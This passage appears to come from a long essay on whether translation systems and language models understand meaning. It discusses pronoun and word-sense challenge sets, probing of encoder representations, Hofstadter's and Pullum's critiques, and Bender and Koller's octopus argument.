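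A model that follows any one of the first three cues gets exactly half of the sentences right, but never both sentences in a pair. A model that guesses also gets half of the sentences right, but it gets both right in a quarter of the pairs. Scoring pairs therefore reveals a difference that scoring single sentences does not.

Word association is harder to rule out, because it happens to give the correct answer both times. One way to test for it is to change the sentence to "The trophy fits into the suitcase because it is small enough". Here "small enough" describes the trophy, while "large enough" would describe the suitcase, so a model that only associates "small" with suitcases would fail. A model might also have learned the general pattern that when A doesn't fit into B because "it" is too large, "it" is A, which would be real knowledge about containers however the model learned it.

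### Keeping track of the doctor

Tracking which person a pronoun refers to does help a system translate some sentences. Ugray and Lewis gave the system they had trained on correctly matched subtitles a Spanish sentence about "la doctora", a female doctor who couldn't attend a conference. The sentence ended "por eso le conté los detalles importantes yo mismo", which the system translated as "so I told her the important details myself". The Spanish "le" can mean "him" or "her". The translation began with "The doctor", which doesn't show gender either, so the decoder couldn't have taken "her" from its own output. The gender must have come from "doctora", nine words before "le".

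Ugray and Lewis then added a clause about the professors and students who had organised the conference, and another about the lack of time. This put 33 words between "doctora" and "le". The system still wrote "her", even though the nearest word marked for a person's gender was now the masculine "mismo", which refers to the speaker.

The system learned to track the doctor because doing so lowers the loss. Suppose it would give "her" a probability of 0.3 without tracking the doctor and 0.9 with tracking. The loss on that word then falls from 1.204 to 0.105 nats. Film dialogue often contains "him" and "her", and endings such as the one on "doctora" are a reliable clue to which is correct, so tracking could lower the loss many times during training.

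The example still doesn't show that the system identified whom the speaker told. A cruder rule that writes "her" whenever the sentence contains a feminine word for a person would give the same result. Ugray and Lewis report no version with "el doctor", nor one with a woman and a man who could both be the person told. Translating a sentence with two candidates would also require knowledge of the world. Poliak, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *On the Evaluation of Semantic Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, give the example "The parent fed the child because she was hungry". A Spanish translator has to make the child a girl, "la niña", and knows that "she" is the child because parents feed hungry children.

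### Testing pronouns and word senses by the thousand

Researchers usually test such choices without asking for a translation. They give the model a source sentence, a correct translation and one or more copies of that translation that differ only in the critical word, then check which version gets the highest probability. This contrastive method is quick and gives a clear answer. But Müller, Rios and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* that it shows only that the model ranks one version above another. If asked to translate the sentence, the model might have produced something else.

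Their test set, ContraPro, has 12,000 English subtitles in which "it" becomes German "er", "sie" or "es", with 4,000 of each. In "It could get tangled in your hair", for example, "it" refers to a bat in the previous sentence. The German word for bat, "Fledermaus", is feminine, so "sie" is correct. A model passes only if it gives the correct version a higher score than both others, so guessing would pass about 33% of the time. The table compares a recurrent model that receives one sentence at a time with the best model in the study, which also receives the previous sentence in both languages.

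| Correct pronoun | How often "it" goes with this pronoun in training data | One sentence | With previous sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| es | 33.4% | 85% | 87% |
| sie | 8.4% | 31% | 48% |
| er | 5.8% | 17% | 45% |
| All | | 44% | 60% |

The model without context mostly preferred "es", the most frequent choice. Its accuracy was 38% when the noun was one sentence back and 67% when the noun was more than three sentences back, although it could not see the noun in either case. The accuracy differed because "es" is correct in 27% of the first group and 75% of the second.

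Context raised accuracy by 16 points but raised BLEU on the same sentences by only 0.7, from 19.4 to 20.1, so an ordinary test would hardly have shown the improvement. Later systems of this kind improved slowly, and *Contrastive Learning for Context-aware Neural Machine Translation Using Coreference Information* (2021) reports 60.5% for its best model.

ContraPro tests whether a model can keep track of nouns more than whether it understands them. To translate the bat sentence, a model has to find the noun the pronoun refers to and know its gender, and often only one noun is plausible. *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (2023) describes an English–Russian test set that goes beyond pronouns, with 500 cases in which English omits a verb that Russian has to state. To translate a reply such as "I did", the translator has to find out what the person did.

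ContraWSD tests word senses with ambiguous German nouns such as "Schlange", which can mean a snake or a line of people. According to *Why Self-Attention?* (2018), the German–English part covers 84 senses in about 7,200 examples, with an average of 3.5 wrong translations each. All the ambiguous words are nouns, so the grammar of the sentence can't reveal the right sense. But nearby words often can, as with "bank", so many of the examples don't require the kind of reasoning Bar-Hillel had in mind.

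Idioms require a similar choice between a literal and a figurative translation. In tests by Dankers and colleagues, models stopped translating idioms figuratively when the surrounding words were random, so the models again relied mainly on familiar context.

### When common sense decides

*The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to Bar-Hillel's problem, using 600 pairs of ambiguous Chinese sentences written by experts. In one pair, the first sentence means "Repair the legs of the table" and the second means "The hammer that repairs the table". The Chinese sentences have the same structure and differ only in the last noun. Someone who didn't know what hammers and table legs are for could just as easily translate the first as "The leg that repairs the table". Each sentence comes with a correct translation and an incorrect one that interprets it in the same way as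 the other sentence in the pair.

A Transformer trained on 9 million sentence pairs preferred the correct translation 60.1% of the time. In only 31% of the pairs was it consistent, meaning right both times or wrong both times. In the other 69%, it had one right answer and one wrong one. These pairs contribute half of 69%, or 34.5 points, to its accuracy, so the share of pairs in which both answers were right is

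60.1% − 34.5% = 25.6%

Guessing would give 25%. In the 69%, the model chose the same reading for both sentences, as it would if it had a fixed preference. It did better when the clue was within a short phrase, as with the hammer. For those sentences, the same calculation gives 35%, compared with about 20% for ambiguous words and for sentences that need more context. Accuracy was still rising at 9 million pairs, so more data would probably have helped.

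In 93.7% of the test's items, a person can pick the correct translation from the English alone, because the wrong one makes no sense. BERT-large, a language model that never saw the Chinese, picked correctly in 71.2% of these items. A strong target-side prior, or preference for sensible English, therefore helps on this test, though it works against an accurate translation of Chomsky's sentence. A high score on tests like this one could come partly from that preference.

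Wino-X is better protected against such preferences. Emelin and Sennrich took English schemas from a large existing collection, kept those about objects, and used Google Translate to translate them into German, French and Russian. They removed every case in which both nouns would take the same pronoun. This left 3,774 examples for German, 2,988 for French and 2,238 for Russian. Each noun is the right answer once per pair, so a system gains nothing by always preferring one gender or position.

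They tested nine models, three per language, with between 65 million and 611 million parameters. All of them scored between 49.6% and 51.1%, while bilingual people scored 84% to 88% on samples of 100. Neither size nor translation quality made a difference, although BLEU scores on ordinary text ranged from about 20 to 41. One group of models had also been trained on large amounts of general text before learning to translate, and did no better. The German and Russian models used some genders more often than others, roughly in line with how often each pronoun occurred in the training data.

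### Large language models

These accuracies are out of date. They come from models that were tiny by current standards, and larger language models had already beaten the original English challenge by the time *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) appeared. Pretraining on general text can also help translation models. *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that adding knowledge from pretrained models improved their common-sense reasoning. But *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* (2024) warns against reading too much into a high score on Winograd schemas.

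Contrastive scoring is also hard to use with commercial LLMs, because it needs the model's probability for a translation that the tester supplies, and many services don't provide that probability. Newer studies tend to let the model translate and then grade the result. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (Li, Ji and Tiedemann, 2025) tested whether 12 reasoning models translate better when they reason for longer before they answer. It used eight benchmarks, including the Chinese sentences of He and Wang's group, and another LLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, graded the translations from 0 to 100.

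Switching Grok-3-Mini from low to high reasoning effort hardly changed its scores on the ambiguous sentences. Its average rose by 0.45 points on the 400 sentences with ambiguous words and fell by 0.78 on the 450 short sentences with ambiguous structure. If we assume, for illustration, that a wrong reading lowers a translation's score by 50 points, these changes amount to about four more correct readings in the first set and seven fewer in the second. Either the model already resolved nearly all the ambiguities it could, or extra reasoning didn't fix the rest. The changes in average score don't show which explanation is right, and they can't be converted into an accuracy to compare with the 60.1% from 2020.

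The effect of reasoning was clearer for figurative language. Three models trained on literary metaphors translated similar sentences better as their reasoning grew from 100 to about 500 tokens, then levelled off. They showed no consistent gain on other literary text. Reasoning also helped mid-sized models when they revised a finished draft instead of translating from scratch. This could matter for pronouns, since a model that has written "il" too early can go back and change it, but the reported gain is an average over all the benchmarks.

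### What probes find inside the network

Test scores show only which translation a model selects, so researchers use probes to find out what information the model had. They freeze a trained translation model, take the vector it computes for each word, and train a small separate classifier to predict some property of the word from its vector. If the classifier does well on new text, the vectors contain information about that property.

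Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues probed recurrent encoder-decoders in this way in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019). The table shows the results for encoders, with English as the source language except in the second row. The baseline gives each word, or pair of related words, its most frequent label.

| Property | Baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|
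| Part of speech | 90.1% | 95.8% |
| Full word form (case, number, tense and so on), German | 68.3% | 80.5% |
| Word's role in building the sentence | 72.1% | 91.9% |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 67.1% | 93.4% |
| Semantic tag | 84.2% | 93.4% |
| Semantic relation between two words | 57.3% | 81.5% |

(The paper's running text gives slightly lower figures for the last two, 91.4% and 80%.) The models had learned only to predict translations, and nobody had taught them any of these labels.

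The information is spread over the layers in a rough order. In models with four layers, the first was best for word forms, while grammatical relations were usually clearest in the fourth. The advantage of higher layers was largest for relations between words far apart. Accuracy on semantic tags rose only slightly, from about 88% in the first layer to between 88.1% and 88.6% in the fourth, in a version of the experiment with United Nations text. The fourth layer was better, for example, at distinguishing an "and" that joins two clauses from one that joins two words. A classifier that used all the layers usually did best, so no single layer holds everything about one property.

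As a control, a network was trained to reproduce English sentences in English. It did so almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 96.6, but semantic tags could be predicted from its fourth layer with only 82.1% accuracy, well below the figure for any of the translation models. A network therefore learns information from translating that it does not learn from copying. This agrees with the finding that pre-training on copying helped little with later translation.

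Semantic tags, however, capture only modest distinctions in meaning, such as "this" from "that", or names of people from names of places. Poliak's group tested for more than this. They gave an encoder two sentences separately, joined the resulting vectors, and trained a classifier to decide whether the first sentence supports the second. For example, "Sara adopted Jill, she wanted a child" doesn't support "Sara adopted Jill, Jill wanted a child".

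On pronouns like this one, the classifiers scored between 49.8% and 50.0%, against a baseline of 50% for always giving the same answer. On paraphrases they scored 54.3% to 56.2%, slightly below the baseline of 57%. They did better on the roles people and things play in an event, such as whether someone acted deliberately, scoring 72.1% to 74.2% against a baseline of 65%. But they beat the baseline on only six of 16 properties, mostly ones typical of whoever performs the action. In English, the performer is usually the grammatical subject, so the encoder may have recorded only the grammar.

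The failure on pronouns does not prove that the information was missing. The classifier had only 2,000 training examples, and a network trained directly on the same task also scored 49.5%. Poliak and colleagues reduced each sentence to the encoder's two final states, one from each direction, whereas a real decoder can attend to the vector of every word.

### Information that a model has but doesn't use

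A successful probe has the opposite weakness. It shows that a classifier can read a property from the vectors, but the decoder is a different network and may ignore that property. For another purpose, Belinkov and colleagues probed untrained networks with random weights. The classifier still predicted grammatical relations better from the first layer than from the word vectors alone, because the first layer mixes in information from the surrounding words. An untrained network can't translate, so its decoder makes no sensible use of that information.

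To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. The simplest way is to edit the source. If replacing "la doctora" with "el doctor" changes "her" to "him", the translation depends on the doctor's gender. A more direct method is to alter the vector inside the network. A researcher could shift the vector for "doctora" until a probe classifies it as masculine, leave everything else unchanged, and let the decoder continue. If the decoder still outputs "her", it was relying on something other than what the probe found. The shift can also disturb other information in the vector, so researchers should compare its effect with that of a random shift of the same size.

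Emelin and Sennrich intervened on the deciding word of each schema, such as "large" or "small". They replaced its vector with zeros at the input and measured the effect on the probability of the correct pronoun *w*:

salience = *p*(*w* | full source) − *p*(*w* | source without the deciding word)

If "elle" has a probability of 0.9 with "small" in the sentence and 0.4 without it, the salience of "small" is 0.5. If a model identifies what "it" refers to, the deciding word should have a much higher salience than the other words. The average difference ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 standard deviations across the nine models, and in three of them it was not statistically significant. Even the English–Russian model, which had the largest difference, scored only 50.1% on the test. The deciding word somewhat affected its choice of pronoun, but didn't lead it to the right one.

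They then tried to make the models use the word. Simply training further on some of the schemas, which are balanced between genders, reduced the gender bias of the German and Russian models by over 70%. Accuracy rose by at most 3.2 points, so the bias had been hiding a lack of anything better. Next they added a penalty to the loss for each pronoun:

penalty = 1 − *p*(correct pronoun) / *N* + *p*(most probable wrong pronoun) / *N*

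*N* is the sum of the probabilities of all the pronouns in question. If "elle" is correct but has a probability of 0.3 against 0.6 for "il", the penalty is 1.33. If the two probabilities are swapped, it falls to 0.67. The researchers gave the penalty a weight of 100, so a pronoun choice that barely affects the ordinary loss had a large effect on the total loss.

Compared with further training alone, the penalty raised accuracy from 52% to 59% for French and from 52% to 56% for German, while Russian stayed at 53%. The deciding word also mattered more, with its score rising from 0.04 to 0.17 for French and from 0.12 to 0.18 for German. A stronger incentive thus made two of the three models use a clue that was already in the source, but they remained far less accurate than the bilingual raters. To learn what "too small" implies about a trophy and a suitcase, a model also needs examples of many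 such situations, and a thousand or two training sentences contain very few.

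## Whether translating nonsense shows a lack of understanding

Sentences like the one about the trophy and the suitcase test understanding fairly directly, but the public argument about whether translation systems understand anything has drawn at least as much on gibberish. The reasoning behind it goes roughly like this:

1. The system translates meaningless input as readily as meaningful input.
2. A translator who understood the text would notice that it was meaningless and do something different.
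3. So the system doesn't understand what it translates.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Nobody can understand 20 "ba"s, because they have no meaning. The premises show that the system failed to notice this, but the conclusion is about every sentence it translates. It would follow only if anyone who understands ordinary text also notices when text stops making sense, and people don't always notice. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know it was Noah.

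Whether the premises hold also depends on the kind of input. The second premise is false for "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", because a faithful translation is just as absurd as the original. Noticing the contradictions wouldn't change the translation, so the translation can't show that the translator failed to notice them.

A careful human translator does treat invented words differently from the translation services. Hofstadter coined English words for his mock Swedish, while the services of 2022 mostly used real ones. But a Swede who saw "trämplissorna" in a text message might well take it for a typo, and training on misspelled text rewards that guess. The outputs are good evidence that the services didn't distinguish deliberate inventions from mistakes, which is a much smaller failing than not understanding Swedish.

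The argument works best for repeated characters. Any competent translator would query the file, and Google's system in 2017 did not. Yet the filter that Liberman proposed for unlikely input would have stopped most of these outputs, and a system with such a filter would understand exactly as much as before. It might also have stopped the reader of Language Log who typed "buffalo" seven times, which looks like junk but can be read as a grammatical English sentence about bison that bully other bison. (Google's German version left the first word alone and followed it with six "Büffel".)

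The second premise also depends on the translator being free to object. LLMs are often told to translate without commentary, and a person given the same instruction would also have to write something for the "ba"s.

### Hofstadter's case

Hofstadter's best evidence comes from sentences that make sense. In *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), an essay for The Atlantic, he tested Google's new neural system with a remark about a house where everything comes in pairs, including "his car and her car, his towels and her towels". French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so the system's "sa voiture et sa voiture" lost the contrast between his and hers, which was the point of the remark. Hofstadter then wrote his own French version, marking the owners with "à elle" and "à lui", but Google translated the phrase about the cars back into English as "his own car and his own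 car".

Quartz's *Q&A*, an interview with Hofstadter, has an even better example, in which a German sentence meaning "The maid brought in the soup" was translated as "The maid entered the soup". The German sentence made sense, so the absurd translation can't be excused as faithful to a strange source.

Hofstadter's explanation is that the network's statistics "merely relate words to other words, not to ideas". He expected that even a much larger database wouldn't help. He also warned about the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to credit fluent software with understanding. It is named after a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist and made many users feel that it understood them. Because of this tendency, he considers a fluent translation of ordinary text weak evidence of understanding.

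Hofstadter's later article in Inference applies this view to nonsense. The services, he writes, "have no notion of what meaningfulness and meaninglessness are". As evidence, he notes that they answered in seconds, where he would have needed perhaps half an hour, and that their three versions differed wildly. Neither is strong evidence. The same network on a slower computer would take longer without understanding more. Translations should also be expected to differ when the source has no meaning to agree on, and Hofstadter himself says he could translate one of his phrases "in a million other ways".

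His better point is that the services failed to recognize the joke. He agrees that a translator should convey nonsense, but complains that the services turned it into solemn English about voles and slivers of wood.

In the comments on *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018), a Language Log post by the Sinologist Victor Mair, a doctoral student in language processing objected that Hofstadter's explanations of particular errors were guesswork. One explanation concerned a German passage about professors who wanted to protect their universities from the "Ungeraden". Hofstadter preferred "undesirables" to Google's "the 'odd'", and he attributed Google's choice to the word's usual translation. The student pointed out that such a network can in principle use context to choose a better one. Another reader thought "odd" was closer, because the book's author, a mathematician, had put the word in quotation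 marks, apparently as a pun on odd numbers. The author had checked Hofstadter's version, so "undesirables" is presumably acceptable, but the passage is a poor example of an error that only a machine would make.

Mair replied that Hofstadter had applied the wrong standard, because nobody should expect a machine to match a skilled translator when its purpose is to give readers the gist. A reader in Taiwan answered that it sometimes failed to convey even the gist. After reading Google's translation of a restaurant review of about 50 characters, he couldn't tell whether the reviewer liked the place. In any case, a tool can be useful without understanding anything, so Mair's defense doesn't refute Hofstadter's main claim.

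A more direct objection is that Hofstadter treats his own way of working as the standard. He says he lets images and memories form before looking for words in the other language. That may be an excellent method, but it needn't be the only one. People translate war memoirs without having fought in a war, and Hofstadter's essay describes a similar case. He couldn't make sense of a Chinese phrase that reads literally as something like "south study walking" until he searched the web and learned that it meant an aide to the Qing emperor. He translated it as "South Study special aide". He got the missing knowledge from text, though he brought a lifetime of experience to reading it.

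His forecast about data has held up poorly, at least for translation quality. The LLMs that now dominate translation contests learned from far more text than the system he tested. Better translations alone don't settle whether these models also have what he calls ideas.

### Errors unlike a translator's

Geoffrey Pullum, in comments Liberman published on Language Log, argued that Google Translate's errors differ in kind from a human translator's. He wrote that people assume the program goes wrong as a human does, by picking the wrong sense from a dictionary, misreading a construction or missing an idiom. The Thai strings, he said, showed "something wildly, disastrously different", and no one could have predicted at which number of repeats the English would change. He concluded that he wouldn't want to be in a parking lot with a self-driving car programmed by the same people.

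Translating nonsense is good evidence that the system's process differs from a person's, and a reason not to trust the system far outside its training data. It is weaker evidence that the system lacks understanding. On sentences closer to ordinary text, networks and people can fail in similar places, as Gulordava's group found with Italian agreement. A commenter on Pullum's remarks added that human thinking also fails spectacularly at its margins, but that we forgive these failures because we are used to them.

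Pullum's contrast between easy and bizarre input was less sharp than he thought. He had offered "La plume de ma tante est sur la table" as an example of French that no machine could get wrong. A reader then typed a similar sentence one word at a time. "La plume de ma" became "The pen of my", but adding "tante" changed it to "My aunt's feather". When the reader added that the plume was on an uncle's desk, the system went back to "pen". Pullum admitted that he had been too generous to the machines. The system may have used the desk as a clue to the right sense, or it may have recognized a stock phrase from French textbooks, and the translation would be the same either way.

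### Learning from form alone

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, offer a more general argument, and it doesn't depend on any errors. By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language:

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as recovering the speaker's communicative intent, which is what the speaker wants to get across. They distinguish this intent from the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same in every context. A language model trains only on expressions. Since nothing in its data shows the intents or conventional meanings that go with them, Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn to link expressions to either, however much text it sees.

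Their best-known illustration is an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often answered that way, and A may be satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected "stick" or "bear" with anything. Its earlier replies had seemed meaningful because A read meaning into them.

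If this argument is right, a system trained only on form wouldn't understand even if it handled every input perfectly, so tests with nonsense are irrelevant to whether it understands. Bender and Koller accept a version of this for translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, without paired sentences, and so learn only from form. If such systems ever matched ordinary ones, Bender and Koller write, the "perhaps surprising" consequence would be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

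Paired translations give a model more information than single-language text does, because someone who understood both sentences has in effect certified that they mean the same thing. Bender and Koller allow that data sets go beyond pure form if they state how the meanings of two texts are related, and a parallel corpus seems to qualify. The extra information is valuable. With Guerin's artificial languages, a thousand pairs were enough to determine nearly all the word matches.

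But the pairs still don't connect either language to the world. Ideally, they show which English and French expressions share a meaning, but they don't show what that meaning is. Suppose we replaced every meaning with another, making the same replacements in both languages and never giving two meanings the same replacement. Expressions that shared a meaning before would still share one. The corpus pairs "cat" with "chat" and "dog" with "chien", and it would look exactly the same if "cat" and "chat" meant dog, and "dog" and "chien" meant cat.

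A person with a perfect phrasebook for two languages that they can't read would be in the same position. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room (1980) makes a similar point about computers in general. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following rules in a library of books. To people outside, the answers look like a Chinese speaker's, but Searle holds that there is no understanding anywhere in the room. His argument assumes perfect behavior, so nonsense tests can't support or refute it. The rules could tell the person to write "this makes no sense" in Chinese, and in his view there would still be no understanding. Hofstadter's essay rejects conclusions of this kind, dismissing as "facile nonsense" the view that computers are made of the wrong stuff to have meanings. New Savanna's *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018)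 interprets this as a dig at Searle.

Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predict that a system's behavior will eventually reveal its lack of understanding. They gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current LLMs can give usable advice in such cases, which counts against the prediction. But they might have gained this ability in a way the argument allows, since many also train on images, or on code with the results of running it, and Bender and Koller accept both as partial contact with something beyond form. The argument therefore applies more clearly to a dedicated encoder-decoder than to the largest models of 2026.

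The weakest step in the octopus argument is probably the claim that, because people keep finding new things to say, an octopus without meaning would have to memorize infinitely many replies. Systems can also generalize. The models that Lupyan and Yang tested recovered much of a student essay from its nonsense version, and they can't have memorized the answer because the essay was unpublished.

### Meaning as a network of relations

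Exchanging cats and dogs would also require exchanging purring and barking, kittens and puppies, and so on, because text describes how all of these go together. A learner that sees only text can't rule out a complete exchange, but it does learn how all these words are related. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that such relations make up much of meaning. On their view, a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of concepts that nobody learns by perceiving the thing itself.

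The philosopher Robert Brandom's inferentialism is a related theory, in which the meaning of a claim depends on what follows from it and what would justify it. By that standard, translating Chomsky's sentence hardly tests understanding. Someone who understands "colorless" can infer that a colorless thing isn't green, but a translator that can't draw that inference can still produce the same French. Asking the system whether a colorless thing can be green would be more informative.

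Two papers that take inferentialism seriously raise objections. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that even inferentialism requires some contact with the world, since speakers must be able to look at a cat and say "this is a cat". Brandom's "strong" version includes the situations in which people make a claim, and *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) suggests that models that also process images could fit it.

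The other objection is about responsibility. For Brandom, asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can hold you to. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that language models only propose moves in the game of making assertions, and that people decide what the moves are worth. This describes translation services fairly well, since a professional who hands in a translation vouches for it, but nobody could hold Google's system to its warning about the end times. However, the system would be no more accountable if every translation were perfect, so its translations of nonsense aren't evidence for this objection.

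A different reply grants that the model itself has no contact with the world. We can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without ever having seen it, because we belong to a community that uses the name. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that LLMs may gain the ability to refer to things from the same community, through its text. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

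Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas object to the contrast between understanding and "mere" pattern matching, because human reasoning also relies heavily on patterns. If relying on patterns ruled out understanding, it would rule out much of human understanding as well. For example, people who can define an even number sometimes take 798 for odd, and people who define triangles correctly leave out lopsided ones when they pick triangles from a set of pictures.

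They also describe *The Gostak*, a text adventure from 2001 written in invented words with English grammar. Its name comes from the sentence "The gostak distims the doshes", from which a reader can infer that doshes are countable and that a gostak can distim them. A model without web access couldn't define the game's words, but after playing for ten minutes with no human help, it correctly explained "dape" as a command the game accepts. Many of its other definitions were vague, such as "an action related to interaction with gitches", so this is modest evidence. It is interesting mainly because the model could type commands and see what happened, as well as predict text. This is a small version of the contact that Bender and Koller's octopus lacked.

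Piantadosi and Hill argue that we can't determine what a model's words mean to it from its architecture, training data and loss. I find this hard to dispute on any of these theories.

 For that, researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another, as the probing studies began to do.

### When grammar stood in for meaning

In one recent experiment, answering nonsense did reveal a failure to use meaning. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that a model which answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

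To find out why, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open LLMs, on 21,606 statements of fact. Each kind of fact had its own grammatical pattern. A statement about countries might say that Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France, while one about genres said that a work "evidently shares an established relationship with" its genre. Both wordings mean only that two things are connected, so a model that relied on meaning should complete a sentence about Paris with "France" whichever wording is used.

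The researchers then changed the words of the prompts and tried each fact with a pattern from another domain. The table shows the share of correct answers for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Words in the prompt | Usual pattern for this kind of fact | Pattern from another domain |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
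| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

Replacing key words with their opposites barely changed the score, but using another domain's grammar cut it by more than half. This difference is more informative than the model's response to nonsense alone, because a model that had memorized "Paris, France", or that inferred what the user probably meant, would have done well with both grammatical patterns.

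In the row for random words, the model was right only 13% of the time, so grammar alone was usually not enough. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore not a typical example. The training set was also built so that grammar perfectly predicted the kind of fact, so the results show that models can learn such a shortcut, but not how often they do.

Tests on existing models gave similar results. When GPT-4o classified the sentiment of tweets, it scored 69% in-domain and 36% cross-domain on prompts with synonyms. But in this test the researchers counted a pattern as in-domain if the model had already answered correctly with it, which accounts for some of the gap. Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know whether the model trained on the data in question. They also didn't test any reasoning models.

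### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who argue from a model's translations of nonsense often confuse three claims that each need separate evidence: that the training loss doesn't directly reward a skill, that the trained model lacks the skill, and that the model has the skill but doesn't use it in the task at hand.

We can tell from the loss formula and the training data, without running the model, that the loss doesn't reward a skill such as declining to translate. This doesn't show that the model can't recognize gibberish. Some LLMs can restore English from text full of invented words, though nobody trained them to do it.

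To show that a model lacks a skill, researchers need failures across many tasks in which the skill would help, including tasks that test it directly. A single bad translation or failed probe is far from enough. Emelin and Sennrich came close to this standard with their tests and further training on ambiguous pronouns.

The remaining possibility is that a model has a skill and doesn't use it. Showing this requires evidence that the same weights succeed under other conditions. Suppose an LLM is shown 100 absurd sentences and 100 ordinary ones, and correctly classifies 190 of the 200 by whether they make ordinary sense. When asked to translate the same sentences, it doesn't comment on any of them. Its lack of comment is then not evidence that it can't recognize absurd sentences. If it had classified only about 100 correctly, no better than guessing, there would be a much stronger case that it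 lacks the ability.

The OLMo models may well be an example of this. They had been trained on about 3 trillion tokens before the experiment, so they had probably learned what many of the antonyms meant, but fine-tuning had made grammar easier to rely on. To confirm this, someone would have to ask the same fine-tuned models about the words directly. Zimmerman and colleagues suspect that models often have trouble controlling what guides their output, and that their difficulties don't come only from what they have or haven't learned.

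A dedicated encoder-decoder can't answer questions about its input, so researchers have to examine its internals instead. They could train a probe to tell sentences from meaningless strings using the encoder's vectors, then shift those vectors, as in the example of "la doctora". If the probe worked but the shift didn't change the translation, the decoder probably doesn't use the difference. Nobody seems to have tried this on the systems that produced the famous examples, and outsiders can't, because Google never released them.
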